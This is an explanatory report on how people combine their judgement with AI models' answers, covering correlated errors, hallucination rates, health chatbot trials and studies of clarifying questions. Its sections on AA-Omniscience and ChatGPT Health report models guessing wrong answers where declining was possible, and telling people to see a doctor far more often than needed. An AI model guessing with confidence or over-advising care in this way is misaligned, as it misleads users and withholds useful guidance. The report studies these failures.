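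Cov(θ - H, M) = n × Cov(M, θ) - Cov(e_H, e_M)

Here n is the noise share of the human signal, Var(H | θ) / Var(H), the fraction of its variation unrelated to the truth. The first part is the model's credit for following the truth, scaled by n because an accurate person already has most of that information. The second part subtracts the shared error, which is positive when the two signals tend to err in the same direction.

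A guarantee has to hold in the worst case, when the model follows the truth as weakly as the person thinks possible and the shared error takes its largest possible value, γ. Byun and Wilder prove that a rule which gives the model positive weight and surely beats ignoring it exists only if

γ < δ × n

In words, the worst-case shared error must be smaller than the model's minimum covariance with the truth times the noise share of the human signal. When this holds, the largest gain that such a rule can guarantee is

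(δ × n - γ)² / Var(M)

If δ is 0.4, n is 0.5 and the model's signal has a variance of 1, the shared error must stay below 0.2.

| Worst-case shared error | Best weight on the model | Guaranteed fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| -0.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 or more | 0 | None |

If the truth also has a variance of 1, the person's squared error without the model is 0.5, so a fall of 0.04 is an 8% improvement. A shared error halfway to the limit removes three quarters of that improvement. The condition is harder for experts to meet because their signals contain less noise. With a noise share of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the limit on shared error drops from 0.2 to 0.08.

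Because the person knows how closely M follows H, δ and γ are linked, and the condition simplifies to δ > Cov(M, H). In other words, it must be certain that the model covaries more with the truth than with the person's own signal. People can measure the covariance with their own signal by comparing their estimates with the model's, but establishing the covariance with the truth requires either known outcomes or an assumption.

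None of this applies to an ideal reasoner who knows the exact covariances. That person could gain from any model whose signal is related to their error, and could give a negative weight to a model that tends to make their errors worse.

Byun and Wilder extend the result to yes-or-no choices, such as whether to fund an experiment. Their rule changes a person's no to a yes only if even a pessimistic estimate of the chance of success supports it, and a yes to a no only if even an optimistic estimate does. As the shared error grows, fewer cases meet this standard, so the rule more often keeps the person's own choice.

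This standard is demanding, and a model that fails it may still be worth using. Someone who thought the weather model equally likely to catch 60% or 70% of rainy days would gain 0.25 per day on average by following it. That risk is reasonable when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but a hospital might not want to take it with patients.

### Forecasts by people and GPT-5

Byun and Wilder measured how much error people and language models share in practice, using two sets of predictions. They compared GPT-5 with human experts on 181 questions about future events from the benchmark ForecastBench. They also compared the smaller GPT-5-mini with people at predicting the size of each effect in 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the experiments.

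They then tried to lower the correlation by changing the prompt. In some prompts, they asked the model to estimate the likely human error and correct for it. In others, they asked it to reason differently from a human's written explanation or from its own first attempt, and in one they told it to ignore the background information. The correlation turned negative in only 1 of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset.

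| Prompt | Error correlation, ForecastBench | Error correlation, experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Correct for the likely human error | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Reason differently from own first attempt | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Reason differently from a human | 0.985 | Not tested |
| Be contrarian | 0.498 | -0.338 |

The crude contrarian prompt told the model to give an "unreasonable prediction" on the opposite side from typical forecasters. On the experiments, this raised the model's own squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Human forecasts alone, after rescaling to fit the outcomes as well as possible, had an error of 0.00524. Adding the ordinary model's predictions reduced this by about 3%, and adding the contrarian predictions reduced it by about 6%. The less accurate predictions therefore improved the human forecasts more, although with so many prompts tried, the best result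 may be partly luck. The 3% reduction also shows that a small gain is possible despite a modest positive correlation.

### Shared mistakes and shared luck

The correlation of 0.963 between experts' errors and GPT-5's comes partly from the kind of question ForecastBench asks, so it isn't enough to show that they make nearly identical mistakes. Each question asks for the probability of an event that will either happen or not. If it happens, every forecast below 100% was too low, and if it doesn't, every forecast above 0% was too high. Two forecasters therefore always miss in the same direction on a question, unless one of them is exactly right. If either forecaster's errors average out to zero over all the questions, the correlation can't be negative, whatever the prompt.

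Suppose half of a set of events each have a 30% chance of happening, the other half each have a 70% chance, and nobody could know more than this in advance. Two forecasters estimate these chances with independent errors, typically of about 10 percentage points. The unpredictable part of the outcome contributes 0.21 to each forecaster's average squared error and their own misjudgement contributes 0.01, so their total errors have a correlation of 0.21 / 0.22, or about 0.95, even though their misjudgements are unrelated. Averaging the two forecasts would still halve the avoidable part of the squared error.

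Two sets of forecasts for yes-or-no events can therefore have highly correlated errors even when the judgements behind them are quite different. Tiwari and colleagues assessed language models' forecasts with a more informative formula, which tests whether the difference between two forecasts predicts the error of one of them. The unpredictable part of the outcome enters both errors equally, so it cancels out of the difference.

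The ForecastBench numbers are also hard to believe. The human experts' mean squared error is 0.514, but answering 50% to every question would give 0.25. GPT-5 scored 0.451 with the ordinary prompt and 0.216 when told to be unreasonable. If forecasts and outcomes both run from 0 to 1, the experts and GPT-5 must have been confidently wrong on many questions, and telling GPT-5 to be unreasonable must have more than halved its error. A mismatch in scale or coding seems more likely than such poor forecasting. The appendix explains how Byun and Wilder rescaled the human signal in their simulations, but not how they scaled the errors on real questions. Since the same outcome enters both errors, a mismatch could also inflate the correlation.

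The correlation of 0.216 from the social science experiments is better evidence. An effect can be larger than one forecast and smaller than another, so two forecasts can err in opposite directions. Some of the correlation may still come from chance variation in the measured effects, which neither people nor models could have predicted. The figure is also for GPT-5-mini, a small model that several newer generations have outperformed.

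Even a trustworthy correlation may not carry over to a new subject. Byun and Wilder fitted a formula for combining human and model predictions on all topics but one, then applied it to the remaining one. For experiments on agenda setting, the formula did as well as one fitted to that topic. For experiments on immigration attitudes, its squared error was about six times that of the formula fitted to that topic (0.00294 against 0.00047). On ForecastBench, the formula fitted to other topics sometimes did better than the one fitted to the topic itself, perhaps because it was fitted to more data. Users may therefore have to relearn how far to trust a model when they move to a new subject.

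### Counting the same evidence twice

Byun and Wilder's cautious user knows how closely the model's answers follow their own, but most people probably don't keep track of this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* studies a person who knows how accurate they and the model each are, but treats the two opinions as independent even though both rest partly on the same evidence. This is called correlation neglect. For example, a doctor who suspects an infection because of a blood test becomes more confident when a model suspects one too, although the model may have relied on the same test.

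In the framework, all evidence consists of equally informative clues. The person's estimate is the average of the clues they have seen, and the model's estimate is the average of its own. The overlap λ is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. The more clues behind an estimate, the greater its precision, which is the inverse of its error variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of general background knowledge, τ_H that of the person's clues and τ_A that of the model's. A person who neglects the overlap gives the model's estimate the weight it would deserve if every clue behind it were new. Their expected squared error is then

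1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error they believe they now have, and the second is the error added by the overlap. Without the model, their error would be 1/(τ₀ + τ_H).

Suppose a surveyor is valuing a house. Knowledge of the market counts as one clue and a visit to the house provides nine more, so the surveyor's squared error is 1/10 = 0.100 in suitable units. The surveyor then sees a model's estimate.

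| Clues behind the model's estimate | Clues the surveyor already had | Overlap | Surveyor's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.092 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.102 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.093 |

In the third row, the model's estimate uses a clue that the surveyor lacks, but it makes the surveyor slightly less accurate. The surveyor counts three familiar clues twice, which adds more error than the new clue removes. They also become overconfident, believing that their squared error has fallen to 0.071.

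The framework proves a general version of this. If the overlap is at most one half, the model's estimate always improves the person's accuracy, however weak the model is. Above one half, it helps only if

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ - 1)

With an overlap of 0.75, the surveyor needs a model with more than 10 × 0.5 = 5 clues, so the model with four clues does harm and the one with eight does not. The threshold rises with the surveyor's knowledge, so the people most at risk from a weak model are those who already know most of the information it can supply.

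An ideal reasoner would never do worse for seeing the estimate, but would still have difficulty extracting what is new. In the third row, the one new clue makes up only a quarter of the model's average. By the framework's formulas, seeing that average reduces the ideal reasoner's error from 0.100 to 0.097. If the model stated the new clue separately, the error would fall to 0.091, about three times the improvement. A written answer could state that the roof needs replacing, and the surveyor would know at once whether they had already accounted for it.

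Better models will not necessarily overlap less with what people know. If each new model draws more clues at random from the same pool of sources, it picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in roughly constant proportions, so λ barely changes. The benefit to the surveyor still grows, as the fourth row shows, because the model has more unfamiliar clues in total. The overlap would change if the model gained a new source, such as a camera or private records, or if people began to look for different things.

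The framework is theoretical, and the paper includes no experiment on how common correlation neglect is among people who use AI. The paper cites laboratory studies by Enke and Zimmermann in which people neglected correlations between sources of information, and a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse. People can also give advice too little weight, as the participants who judged deepfakes did, and they then need encouragement to rely on it more rather than a warning about double-counting.

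### When the model does not know

A model is more reliable on some questions than on others, and users cannot easily tell which. When it declines to answer, or clearly marks an answer as a guess, they learn something about its reliability on that question.

Under Byun and Wilder's formula, a model's guesses can eliminate the guaranteed gain. Suppose the earlier numbers, a covariance of 0.4 with the truth and a shared error of 0.1, apply to the half of cases where the model has relevant information. In the other half it guesses, so its answers are unrelated to the truth, but the shared error is still 0.1 because the guesses repeat common misconceptions. Over all cases, the covariance with the truth is 0.2 and the limit on shared error falls to 0.1. The shared error equals this limit, so no gain is guaranteed. If the model declined to answer instead of guessing, the user would keep the gain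 of 0.01 in the half of cases it answers.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of whether models recognise the gaps in their knowledge. The original test has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that, at launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

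The company measures guessing with what it calls the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, defines this as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is therefore a share of only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so it can be high even for a model that is usually right. It does not measure the share of all questions that the model gets wrong, or the chance that a given answer is wrong.

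In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model on this test, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description implies, the model gets about 12% of questions wrong and gives a partial answer or none to the other 9%. It therefore guesses on roughly 57% of the questions it cannot answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) and Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, so advanced models do not have to guess often.

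A low rate alone does not make a model useful. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, but it is tiny by current standards and presumably knows far less than the leading models. The next table compares approximate figures for Claude Fable 5.2 with those for an invented model that knows less but rarely guesses. For simplicity, the table counts partial answers as declined.

| Out of 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
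|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Declined | 9 | 58 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 3% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 13% | 5% |

The cautious model's answers are more reliable, but it usually gives none. Which model is better depends on the decision. Users may prefer the model that gives more correct answers when a wrong one would do little harm and they have nowhere else to look, but prefer the cautious model when a wrong answer would stop them from going to hospital, because declining leaves them to ask a doctor.

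The way developers score models affects how often guessing raises the expected score. If a test counts only correct answers, a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.1 to the expected score and declining adds nothing, so guessing never lowers the score. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Neither threshold suits every user. Someone with a sudden headache would want to hear about a possible brain bleed even if its probability were far below 50%, provided that the model described it as a possibility to rule out.

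These rates come from direct factual questions with known answers. A chatbot with web search might find some of the facts it lacks, if it can tell what to search for. The test also includes no human answers, so its results don't distinguish guesses that contradict the user's beliefs from guesses that repeat the user's misconceptions. A contradiction might prompt the user to check, but a user prone to correlation neglect would take a repeated misconception as confirmation.

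## Does the information reach members of the public in conversation?

Bean and colleagues ran a trial that measured how much information is lost at each step when members of the public ask a chatbot about their health. In the trial, two participants with the same sudden headache got opposite advice.

### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about symptoms that someone might develop at home, and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action. The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms in each scenario.

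The research team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned them at random to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group supplied 600 responses between August and October 2024.

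The researchers also gave each model the full written scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with a user mentions one | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer contains one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
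| User picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the model named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often when a participant described the symptoms than when it received the whole scenario. The share fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, so the larger loss came after the participant had seen a relevant condition on the screen. Even if every correct final answer came from the chatbot, only about half of the participants who saw a relevant condition named one in their final answer.

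The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which puts the control group's success rate a little below half. The control group was also more likely to name the serious "red flag" conditions. The trial does not establish why. Perhaps people who read search results keep comparing them with the symptoms, while people who ask a chatbot leave more of that comparison to the chatbot.

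The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. About 43% of all choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

The second outcome, whether users chose the right course of action, is a closer measure of whether people decided better, and it shows a much smaller gap between model and user. Llama 3 alone chose correctly in 48.8% of cases, and its users did not do significantly worse, because the model's own choices were often wrong. GPT-4o's users fell about 20 points short of the model. The widely quoted drop from 94.9% to 34.5% is for naming conditions, and a person can go to the right place for care without knowing what they have.

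The control group comparison measures how people do with a chatbot compared with their usual sources, not with no help at all. Participants also didn't answer alone before using their assigned source, so we can't tell how many began with the right idea and dropped it because of the chatbot.

### What went wrong in the conversations

To find out where the information was lost, the researchers read 30 random transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Participants had just read the missing facts in the scenario, so they presumably left them out because they didn't realize these facts mattered. Several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as whether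 stress could be the cause, which gave the model less room to raise anything else.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others, a model wrote at length about a term in the message that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although everyone in the trial lived in the UK.

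Participants also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is hardly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

Doctors also list several possible causes, but they then ask questions or order tests to narrow the list. The chatbots mostly left the choice to the user, the person least able to make it. Two participants seem to have decided partly by treating the model like a person, and one remarked that it "seemed pretty confident". Others handled the conversation well. One deliberately held back a symptom and later used it to check the model's suggestions, and some steered the model away from its mistakes.

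Thirty transcripts are too few to show how many wrong answers each of these problems caused. The participants were also acting from a script, whereas a person in real pain could answer questions the script did not cover, and might read the reply more carefully or be too ill to finish it. Bean and colleagues add that they chose common conditions, whose symptoms many people know, so results for rare diseases could differ. Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how the participants would do, so the problems in the transcripts would have been hard to foresee from those tests.

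### Trials with newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ date from 2024, and AI companies have released several generations of stronger models since. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but do not know whether people who use them will do better. The models in their trial could already name a relevant condition in almost every written scenario, so medical knowledge was not the main obstacle. A newer model would have to be better at asking for missing facts or at making clear which of its suggestions fits the user's symptoms.

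A larger trial in China used somewhat newer models. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025. According to Syfrah's (2025) copy of the registry record, each participant read one of 48 short health scenarios, listed up to three possible causes and chose how soon to seek care. They then consulted a DeepSeek model (V3 or R1) or an ordinary search engine and answered again. Because participants answered twice, researchers can distinguish the errors they corrected from the right answers they abandoned, which the Oxford trial's design did not allow.

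The registry record contains no results, but it describes an exclusion rule that could affect them. The researchers dropped participants who finished in under three minutes with the search engine or under six minutes with the model. If fast participants are often careless, the six-minute limit would remove more careless people from the model group and make the model look more helpful than it is.

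Some studies have found a benefit, although in different circumstances. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment...* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of a symptom assessment platform. After the assessment, users were less uncertain and their plans for seeking care were more appropriate. The study compared the same users before and after, so it cannot show whether an internet search would have helped as much. The platform was also a symptom checker rather than a general-purpose chatbot. Symptom checkers of this kind typically ask users a series of questions, so users do not have to work out what to mention.

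Training may help people use a general model too. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, the students' top-ranked diagnoses were correct 77.5% of the time with a model and 32.4% without one. But medical students have learned which findings matter and what disease names mean, so their gains do not show what a patient would gain.

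OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test without users, in which researchers presented the tool with 60 clinician-written cases in 16 variations each. The tool recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it recommended too little urgency in 52% of all emergencies. In cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that advise patients, reports that in the same test the tool recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home.

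Too much caution also makes advice less valuable. Marvin Kopka's group at the Technical University of Berlin studied ChatGPT's advice on when to seek care. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that they concluded a system that mostly tells people to see a doctor has little effect on what they decide. In decision theory, a signal that is the same in every case has no information value, even if following it would be safe.

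An OpenAI spokesperson said the ChatGPT Health test did not reflect normal use because the company designed the tool for conversations in which people add context through follow-up questions (Advisory Board, 2026). This is a fair objection to a test with a single written case, but it relies on the missing context coming out in conversation, which often did not happen in the Oxford trial.

### Can the model find out what the user left out?

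According to *CARE-Bench*, the best reply to a vague description of symptoms may be to ask for the missing facts and give a brief safety warning, rather than to write a long answer that mixes home remedies, emergency signs and questions.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague or misleading first description and one that is clinically usable. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history agreed with the final diagnosis.

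Their opening example is a patient who types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". ChatGPT replied with the symptoms of food poisoning, advice about fluids and bland foods such as toast and bananas, a list of warning signs, and then four questions. The third asked about the patient's age and any major medical conditions. A patient with diabetes who had skipped an insulin injection might be developing ketoacidosis, but if they felt ill and stopped reading after the advice on food, they would not see the question that could reveal it.

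Hua and colleagues wrote four cases of this kind, each with a harmless-sounding or very brief opening and more worrying facts in later messages. Besides the vomiting case, they covered stomach pain in a 60-year-old, chest pain in a 25-year-old, and a sore leg after a long journey in someone taking hormonal contraception, which raises the risk of a blood clot. They tested one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026, first with only the patient's messages and then with a short added instruction. The instruction told the model to

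- ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice
- respond directly to any unsafe plan, such as going to sleep or drinking alcohol
- recommend a suitable level of care
- when advising care, write a summary that the patient could read to a clinician.

It contained no facts about the four cases.

| Behaviour | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
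| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions about urgency in the first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in the first reply | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Corrected an unsafe plan once the patient had stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a structured summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

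The instruction clearly changed the order of the conversation and the written record. It was much less effective at drawing out the most important fact in the vomiting case, because two of the three models still didn't ask about chronic illness or medication at the start.

The patient's opening message also made a difference. All three models responded to "chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions, even without the instruction. For the sore leg, all three first suggested treatment for a muscle strain. A patient who has misread their symptoms therefore tends to get advice that fits the misreading. Hua and colleagues point to a similar effect in the ChatGPT Health test. In borderline cases, the tool's recommendations shifted when family or friends played down the symptoms, mostly towards less urgent care.

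This was a small demonstration. Each model answered each case once, and the same researchers wrote the cases, the instruction and the scoring rules. Giving advice before asking questions is also not always unsafe. For example, taking small sips of water does no harm while the patient answers. The researchers also tested the models without the hidden instructions that companies add to their consumer products. In the opening example, the consumer version of ChatGPT asked about medical conditions, though only at the end.

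Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AIPatient Arena*, found the same omission on a much larger scale. They built simulated patients from the hospital records of 437 intensive care patients and had 12 models play the doctor. Each model asked questions one at a time, up to a limit, then summarised the case, made a diagnosis and planned treatment. Another AI system subtracted points for predefined failures, such as repeated questions, and clinicians checked its evaluations.

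The models scored between 4.43 and 4.99 out of 5 for interviewing skill, but only between 2.08 and 3.02 for covering the relevant information. The most common gap was past medical history, which they left out in 62% to 95% of consultations, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 had the highest scores overall and for interviewing, but it omitted past medical history in 93% of consultations, and only two models covered less of the relevant information.

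Nearly all the models also left more than 90% of patients' uncertain answers without a follow-up. If someone with a bad headache was "not sure" how quickly it came on, the model would probably ask nothing more about it.

The limit on questions forced the models to leave some out, so some of these omissions may reflect the test rather than normal behaviour. Intensive care patients also have longer medical histories than most people who type symptoms into a chatbot at home. Still, whether someone has a long-term illness or takes regular medication is among the easiest facts to obtain. Most patients can answer a standard question about this without knowing why it matters, so they wouldn't have to guess what is relevant.

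A system built for the purpose can hold such an interview with real patients. In October 2026, Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reported on a study in The Lancet in which 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Its suggested diagnoses matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of the cases. Doctors watched every conversation. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), they never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, but they intervened to correct or supplement up to six. Google's parent company paid for the study, which had no comparison group. The patients had already arranged to see a doctor, so the study did not test whether the chatbot would have helped them decide to go.

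### What clarifying questions do to the user

If a model does ask questions before it answers, it can take more of the user's situation into account, but the questions may also change how carefully the user reads the answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an online experiment with 180 people.

Each participant worked through three of six everyday scenarios, such as renting an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Every scenario had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with a preference that the description left open. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week but could install it themselves or have someone else do it. Half of the participants got an answer immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, then got an answer that followed those preferences.

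The researchers prepared all the answers in advance. Each participant saw three, of which one met every requirement and the other two each broke one. For example, an answer might recommend a lock that the user could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on screen, so participants could find the error by checking the answer against them.

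| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Feeling that the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Participants who had answered questions accepted more of the assistant's answers, both correct and faulty, and asked for fewer changes. The gap between their acceptance of correct and faulty answers was 24 points, compared with 22 points without questions, so they were not noticeably better or worse at telling the two apart. Their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, but they felt less need to double-check what it had written.

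Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. When the assistant asked no questions, the prepared answers followed a randomly chosen preference, and participants more often asked for a change because they wanted something else. But this does not justify accepting an answer that breaks a requirement. Participants who had answered questions accepted 60% of answers with an error in a part of the plan the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% of answers with an error elsewhere.

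Zheng and colleagues suggest that a topic may feel settled once the assistant has asked about it and used the reply. Alternatively, people may look less closely at a recommendation that matches their wishes. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the assistant always asked about the topic and then gave a matching recommendation. Carelessness does not fully explain the result either, because participants kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the error.

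Because the researchers fixed the number of errors in advance, the experiment measures only the loss of scrutiny when a model asks questions. It leaves out an important benefit of asking, that the model may make fewer mistakes once it knows more. In medicine, a question about insulin could turn dangerous advice into correct advice, which would justify a small loss of scrutiny. Patients usually can't check a medical answer against a list of requirements anyway. But a patient who has answered four questions about food may assume that the chatbot has asked about everything important, and be less likely to mention their diabetes.

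The result also makes satisfaction harder to use as a measure of success. Participants were happier with the assistant that asked questions, even though two thirds of its answers contained an error, the same proportion as for the other assistant.

### What people could have found anyway

People without a chatbot can usually search the web, so a fair estimate of what a model adds must account for search. *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (2025) found that search engines correctly answered 50% to 70% of 150 health questions, and language models about 80%. But the Oxford control group did better than the chatbot users at naming conditions and no worse at choosing care. People who search can skip results that don't fit and compare several pages, so the quality of individual results does not determine how well they do.

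*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM-based search with conventional search. The researchers asked 90 people in the United States to choose vehicles for a delivery business. In each of five tasks, participants had to pick which of two SUVs had more cargo space relative to its length. One group used a conventional search engine, and the other used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences but did not retain earlier questions. The experiment ran in spring 2023, so the tool was far weaker than current ones.

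The first four tasks involved popular vehicles about which the model gave reliable information. People using the model were right 95% of the time and people using the search engine 92%, a difference small enough to be chance. For these easy tasks, the model supplied little that people could not find by searching. But its users were faster, taking about 1.6 minutes per task over the whole experiment, compared with 3.4 for people using the search engine.

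The fifth task included a Toyota 4Runner, and the model tended to mix up the figures for its cargo space with the seats up and with the seats folded down. In this task, 93% of the people using the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the model. Of the 51 people in the model group, 27 received a wrong answer, and all 27 made the wrong choice without going back to check a figure. The other 24 received correct information and all chose correctly.

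This is a very different failure from the one in the Oxford trial, where participants often did not use a correct suggestion. The shopping task told people what to ask and had a single numerical answer, so almost nothing could get lost between the model and the user, and the model's mistakes got through too. The medical scenarios, by contrast, required people to select the relevant symptoms and then choose among several possible conditions.

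Taking the accuracy figures at face value, the model would be less accurate than the search engine if more than about one task in 16 were like the fifth. This estimate is rough, since the model's lead on easy tasks may not be real, but it shows how a small share of uncaught errors can cancel a modest advantage. Someone choosing a restaurant might accept that risk to save two minutes. The users could not have weighed the risk, because they rated the model's results as just as reliable as the other group rated the search engine's. They also liked the experience more, rating it 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.1 in the search engine group.

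In a second experiment, the researchers tried to show people when to check. All 120 participants used a tool built on the older GPT-3. One group saw plain text. A second group saw numbers in red when the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third group also saw numbers with higher probabilities in green. On the task where the model tended to be wrong, accuracy rose from 26% with plain text to 53% with red highlighting and 58% with both colours.

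The highlighting worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants who began by asking the model to compare the two vehicles outright, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question on the difficult task, compared with 2 of 19 with plain text. On the preceding easy task, where checking was unnecessary, 5 of 24 people with highlighting asked a follow-up, so the highlighting mainly added work where it was useful. Ratings of the tool were slightly lower with highlighting, but the difference could be due to chance.

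But more than 40% of people with highlighting chose wrongly, even though conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first on the difficult task, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. They also arranged for the model's errors to occur where its probabilities were low. A model that consistently mistakes one measurement for another may give the wrong number a high probability, and the tool would then show it in green.

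## How much do people's decisions improve when they see a model's answers?

In many controlled experiments, people see the model's answer to the exact question they have to decide. This avoids much of what went wrong in the Oxford trial, where participants had to work out what to tell the chatbot. On average, people do better with the model than without it, but they often don't use good advice.

### The average over many experiments

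The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of them on AI that did not generate text or images. On average, people assisted by AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. But people and AI together scored on average 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

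People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. On average, combining them led to losses in decision tasks and gains in content creation tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises these results and adds that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

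The October 2026 update covers 451 experiments, all on generative AI and almost none included in the first analysis. It shows the same pattern, with augmentation of 0.53 and synergy of -0.35, although only 54 of the experiments also tested the AI alone. The update also found that people gained more from the AI when it was stronger than they were. This fits the earlier finding about synergy, since a stronger model gives people more correct answers and leaves fewer errors for them to fix.

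These averages are a poor guide to any particular task. More than 90% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, perhaps because small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Excluding outliers lowers augmentation to 0.45 and shrinks the synergy loss to -0.20. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably underrepresents the newest models.

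### Physicians with a GPT-5.4 assistant

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger model with expert users. Its 100 cases are based on real electronic consultations, in which a doctor asks a specialist for written advice about a patient. For each case, specialists and other physicians rated many possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, from clearly harmful to clearly needed.

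The researchers recruited 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each wrote management plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

- search engines and medical references, but no AI
- a chat window with GPT-5.4
- any resource they liked, including other AI products.

This produced 606 plans. The researchers scored them on precision, which is the share of a plan's rated actions that were appropriate, and recall, which is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan contained. The overall score combines the two:

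F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each action had a weight of 1, 8 or 24, depending on whether getting it wrong could cause mild, moderate or severe harm.

Physicians' plans scored higher when they could use GPT-5.4, or any resource they chose, than when they worked without AI. Even with this help, their plans scored lower than those the leading models produced alone.

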